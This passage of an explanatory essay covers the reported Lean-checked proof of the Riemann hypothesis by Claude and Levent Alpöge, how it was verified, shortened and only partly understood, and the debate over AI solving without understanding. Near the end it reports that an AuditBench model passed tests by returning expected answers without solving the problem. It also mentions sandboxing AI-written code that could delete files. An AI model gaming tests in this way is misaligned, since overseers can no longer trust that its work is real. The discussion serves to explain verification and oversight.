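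Sutherland and Rubinstein's checks were not circular, even though they ran them with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, because ordinary programs that follow fixed rules produced the verdicts. Both also published what others need to repeat the checks. A checker therefore differs from a verbalizer, whose reliability depends on what it learned in training.

### What people still had to read

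No program can check whether a Lean statement means what mathematicians intend. Buzzard's example is the statement that no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3, which looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so the statement is false (0³ + 0³ = 0³), but it still compiles.

People would eventually notice a mistake that made the theorem false, since nobody could prove it. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous. If someone redefined the zeta function so that it was never zero, the Riemann hypothesis would hold trivially, and every kernel would accept the proof. The comparison with Mathlib ruled this out by confirming that the definitions were standard.

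Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis is short enough to read in a minute. In words, if ζ(s) = 0 for a complex number s, and s is neither a negative even integer nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value at every input, so the statement excludes 1.

Alpöge and Claude also proved the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that help mathematicians count the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. Those statements were new and needed more care. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through them clause by clause. In two of them, a "greater than" sign excludes zeros that do not lie on the 1/2 line, so changing it to "greater than or equal to" would make either statement false.

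Critics also found vacuous intermediate definitions in the 17 million lines, according to Number 10's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a post on a blog about software and public trust. They don't threaten the theorem, because the final statement uses Mathlib's definitions and the kernel checks everything in between, whatever its name. But the definitions could easily mislead someone who reads the code to learn the argument, since a name can suggest much more than the definition contains.

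Other theorems are much harder to read. In October the company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate ones. OpenAI released hundreds of papers that month, 290 of them with Lean code. In about 38 of these, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did, but someone who heard only that "the proof is checked in Lean" could easily have assumed so.

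### Two hundred times too long

Alpöge first said that a prose version of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that he later called this figure a joke and that the real length is 60,000 pages. At five minutes a page, which is fast for mathematics, reading it would take about two and a half years of full-time work. Alpöge deliberately made the text as long as he could, since he couldn't make it readable anyway, and said, "I bet most is unnecessary in the end".

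He was soon proved right about the code. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. They also posted a "readable edition" four times as long, so the shortest proof is apparently not the easiest to follow. Rubinstein checked the compact edition the next day. It proves exactly the same five theorems as the original, and six kernels accepted it.

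Both versions prove the hypothesis, so that outcome can't explain why the first was so long. The length probably reflects what Claude's users asked for, since Alpöge had been working in a hurry without trying to tidy up, and Claude also helped to write the short version. To show that Claude prefers long proofs, someone would need to find the same padding in proofs it wrote for different people under different instructions.

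Nobody has to settle that question before accepting the theorem. The standard for a valid proof was fixed long before Claude existed, and the checkers apply it to the finished proof. The proof would be just as valid whether Claude wanted to understand prime numbers, to please Alpöge or to fool number theorists. Anthropic's investigators had to ask what Mythos 5 believed because they needed to know what it might do next, but checking a finished proof doesn't require predicting what Claude will do.

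### How much mathematicians understood by December

In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three AI-assisted results, announced on 20 November, by how "digested" they were. A readable proof about fluid flow came first, a rougher one second, and the Riemann proof last. At first sight, the Riemann proof seemed to use the full power of modern work on arithmetic geometry and the Langlands programme, a network of deep connections between number theory and other fields. Alpöge could help explain it but was still learning much of the mathematics himself. He had guided the search by analogy with an older proof of a simpler version of the hypothesis, and Claude had done much of the technical work in areas he did not know well.

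The overall strategy is easier to grasp than the length suggests. Bartosz Naskręcki's online guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides it into three steps:

1. Take a certain weighted sum over the primes up to x, and subtract what one would expect on average. There are stretches of numbers, as far out as one likes, in which the result never rises much above √x.
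2. If the zeta function had a zero with a real part greater than 1/2, the sum would have to break through that ceiling. There are therefore no such zeros.
3. Apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, the zeros are arranged symmetrically around the 1/2 line. A zero to the left of the line would have a partner to the right, where there are none, so all of them lie on it.

A zero with real part 0.6 would make the sum swing by an amount that grows roughly like x^0.6. When x is 10^20, that is 10^12, a hundred times √x, and the gap keeps widening as x grows. The first step rules out such swings in the upward direction, which is enough to rule out such a zero.

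The second and third steps use methods that number theorists know well and can follow without an AI. Lean has also checked these steps separately, assuming the bound from the first step. Nearly all the difficulty is in proving that bound. The proof uses chains of *theta lifts*, a way of turning one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Each chain has about √x links, which is ten billion when x = 10^20. Alpöge credits Claude with the idea of making the chains so long.

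Rubinstein has tried to explain the argument for the zeta function in more traditional language. He wrote his guide with Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's programming agent Codex, which is why it had 164 pages the day after the announcement and 265 the day after that. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses in classical terms. It works through the simplest case in full but does not prove any of the thirteen outright. Readers can see what they would need to understand, but they have to go back to the Lean code for the details.

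A guide like this also needs checking, unlike the Lean proof, which the kernel has already checked. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen about OpenAI's earlier solution of a famous problem about fluid flow. They showed that the Lean proof of that result does not correspond to the written proof OpenAI published with it. The kernel's approval of a Lean proof therefore doesn't show that a prose account of the same theorem is correct. An AI's explanation of the Riemann proof may be wrong, as a verbalizer's description of an activation may be, but readers of the explanation can compare each paragraph with code they know to be correct.

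Tony Zador, who says he is not a mathematician, used Claude to map the proof in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*. He sorted the proof's steps into 35 fields of mathematics and did the same for four other theorems. The Riemann proof was spread over the equivalent of 12 fields, the most of the five, and 29% of the links between its steps joined different fields. Zador compares this to Deep Blue's brute-force search and concludes that, as far as anyone can yet tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics. The map can't support that conclusion by itself, because it assigns steps to fields using the names of files and theorems. This shows which fields the proof draws on, but not whether anyone had combined them this way before.

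So by early December, people could read the theorem and follow the last part of the argument unaided. They knew about the rest largely from Alpöge's own account and from guides, at least one of which AI models had helped to write. In late November Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). Mathematicians wanted to find out, and on 1 December hundreds of them crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne discuss the proof (Plus Maths, *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*).

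### The human-written draft

Within hours of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a 940-page draft in which Alessandro Masullo tried to prove the same generalised hypothesis. *Hurried Announcement* (ravivakil, 2026) reports that Masullo had used no AI, and that the number theorist Brian Conrad had been studying the draft for months and found it promising. They had planned to spend another year polishing it.

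About eight hours later, Torres reports, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in the draft. Conrad described it as still "undergoing major revision", and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, wrote on 25 November that by Masullo's own account it was far from ready, so it is not yet a second proof. The reported problems may not all be serious, since AI models often object strongly to errors that are easy to fix. The draft's author can explain its ideas but nobody knows whether they work, whereas the Lean proof was checked by computer before people understood it.

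### Solving and understanding

Many mathematicians had objected to this way of doing mathematics before the Riemann proof appeared. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI could now solve major problems but argued that solving them is only a proxy for understanding. A famous problem is valuable partly because people have usually had to develop new ideas to solve it. If an AI solves it and nobody learns the ideas, mathematicians miss most of what they wanted from a solution.

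The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede go further. In September, they asked in *After Math* (2026) whether AI might "solve" mathematics, as many people say it has solved chess and Go. After Alpöge's announcement, they argued in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must be something people can share and understand, and must give them insight. By that definition, 17 million lines of Lean are not a proof. They point out that proofs by people are often incomplete and contain small mistakes, so mathematicians must value them for more than flawless logic.

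That is a good reason to want more than Lean code, but the definition implies that the code is not a proof, even though it settled the hypothesis. Mathematicians can now rely on the hundreds of results that assumed the hypothesis, whatever they call the code. We can call the code a proof and still say that it lacks an explanation.

Conrad made a different complaint, that it was "frankly completely outrageous" of Alpöge to release a proof he did not fully understand. Frank Calegari, a number theorist who blogs as Persiflage, disagreed in *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026). He thinks Conrad assumes that a proof can exist only if its author understands it, which used to be true. He compares Alpöge to someone who found a book containing the proof and took it off the shelf, though he later agreed that this makes Alpöge sound too passive. Calegari concludes that "Now the work on RH can begin", since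 other people can read the proof.

One reader of Persiflage added that nobody understands the whole proof of the classification of finite simple groups either, yet mathematicians accept it. The comparison is only partly fair. People wrote that proof, so each part had at least one person who understood it, but the hardest part of the Riemann proof may never have had one.

In October 2026, the month before the Riemann hypothesis proof, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that a certain kind of logic puzzle always takes exponentially more time as it gets bigger. That refutation also came with a Lean proof. According to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), researchers posted simpler proofs within days, which is the best evidence that people can come to understand a result after a computer has checked it. For the Riemann hypothesis, it was the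 code that was quickly simplified, and Claude helped write the simpler version.

The two problems may be too different for one to predict the other. Refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis only requires describing one fast method and showing that it works, so researchers had a specific method to study and improve. The Riemann proof has to rule out every misplaced zero, and it draws on subjects that take years to learn, so people may well need much longer to simplify it.

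Mathematicians would also need a reason to digest the proof. Tao has argued that they should give less credit for being first to prove a theorem and more for digesting proofs, until each theorem has "its right proof rather than its first proof". Few people are available to read proofs even now. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* describes how Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days to check the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. None of that code can enter Mathlib for now, because Mathlib does not accept reviews by AI and its human reviewers already have more than 600 active submissions waiting. The chess grandmasters learned from AlphaZero only after researchers had picked out a few dozen suitable positions, and someone will have to pick out the ideas in this proof in the same way.

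Zador thinks that people feel they understand a theory when it is small enough to fit in their heads, and that some true theories may be too large for that. The reduction from 17 million lines to 76,000 gives some reason to hope that the Riemann proof is not one of them. But 76,000 lines of code are still far more than anyone can hold in mind, so whether people can understand the proof depends on how much further they can compress its ideas.

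### Why most decisions have no proof checker

Mowshowitz reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky reacted to the proof by warning that the same methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Few decisions outside mathematics allow a test this definite. For such a test, someone first has to state exactly what counts as success. That statement took one line for the Riemann hypothesis, thanks to years of earlier work on Mathlib, and thousands of lines for the finite simple groups. Nobody has a comparable definition of a good treatment for a patient, or of a particle accelerator that works and harms no one.

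Even with an exact definition, a proof would apply only to a mathematical model of the patient or the accelerator, and the model might be wrong. People would still have to wait for the actual result. They can examine a proof before anyone relies on it, but a patient has to take the medicine before anyone can see what it does.

A checker also covers only what people use it to check, so a program can contain a valid proof and still do something else as well. When Buzzard tested the Fermat proof, he compiled it in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of a computer, because code written by an AI could in theory delete his files. The people who checked the Riemann proof ran their checkers on an exported copy that could not execute anything, in case the original contained malicious code.

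Most tests of an AI's work are much weaker than a kernel. Programmers usually try new software on a limited set of examples, and one of the models in AuditBench had learned to pass such tests by returning the expected answers without solving the problem. A kernel prevents this by checking every step. When people can check only a few cases, they have to predict what the system will do in the others, so what it is trying to achieve matters again.
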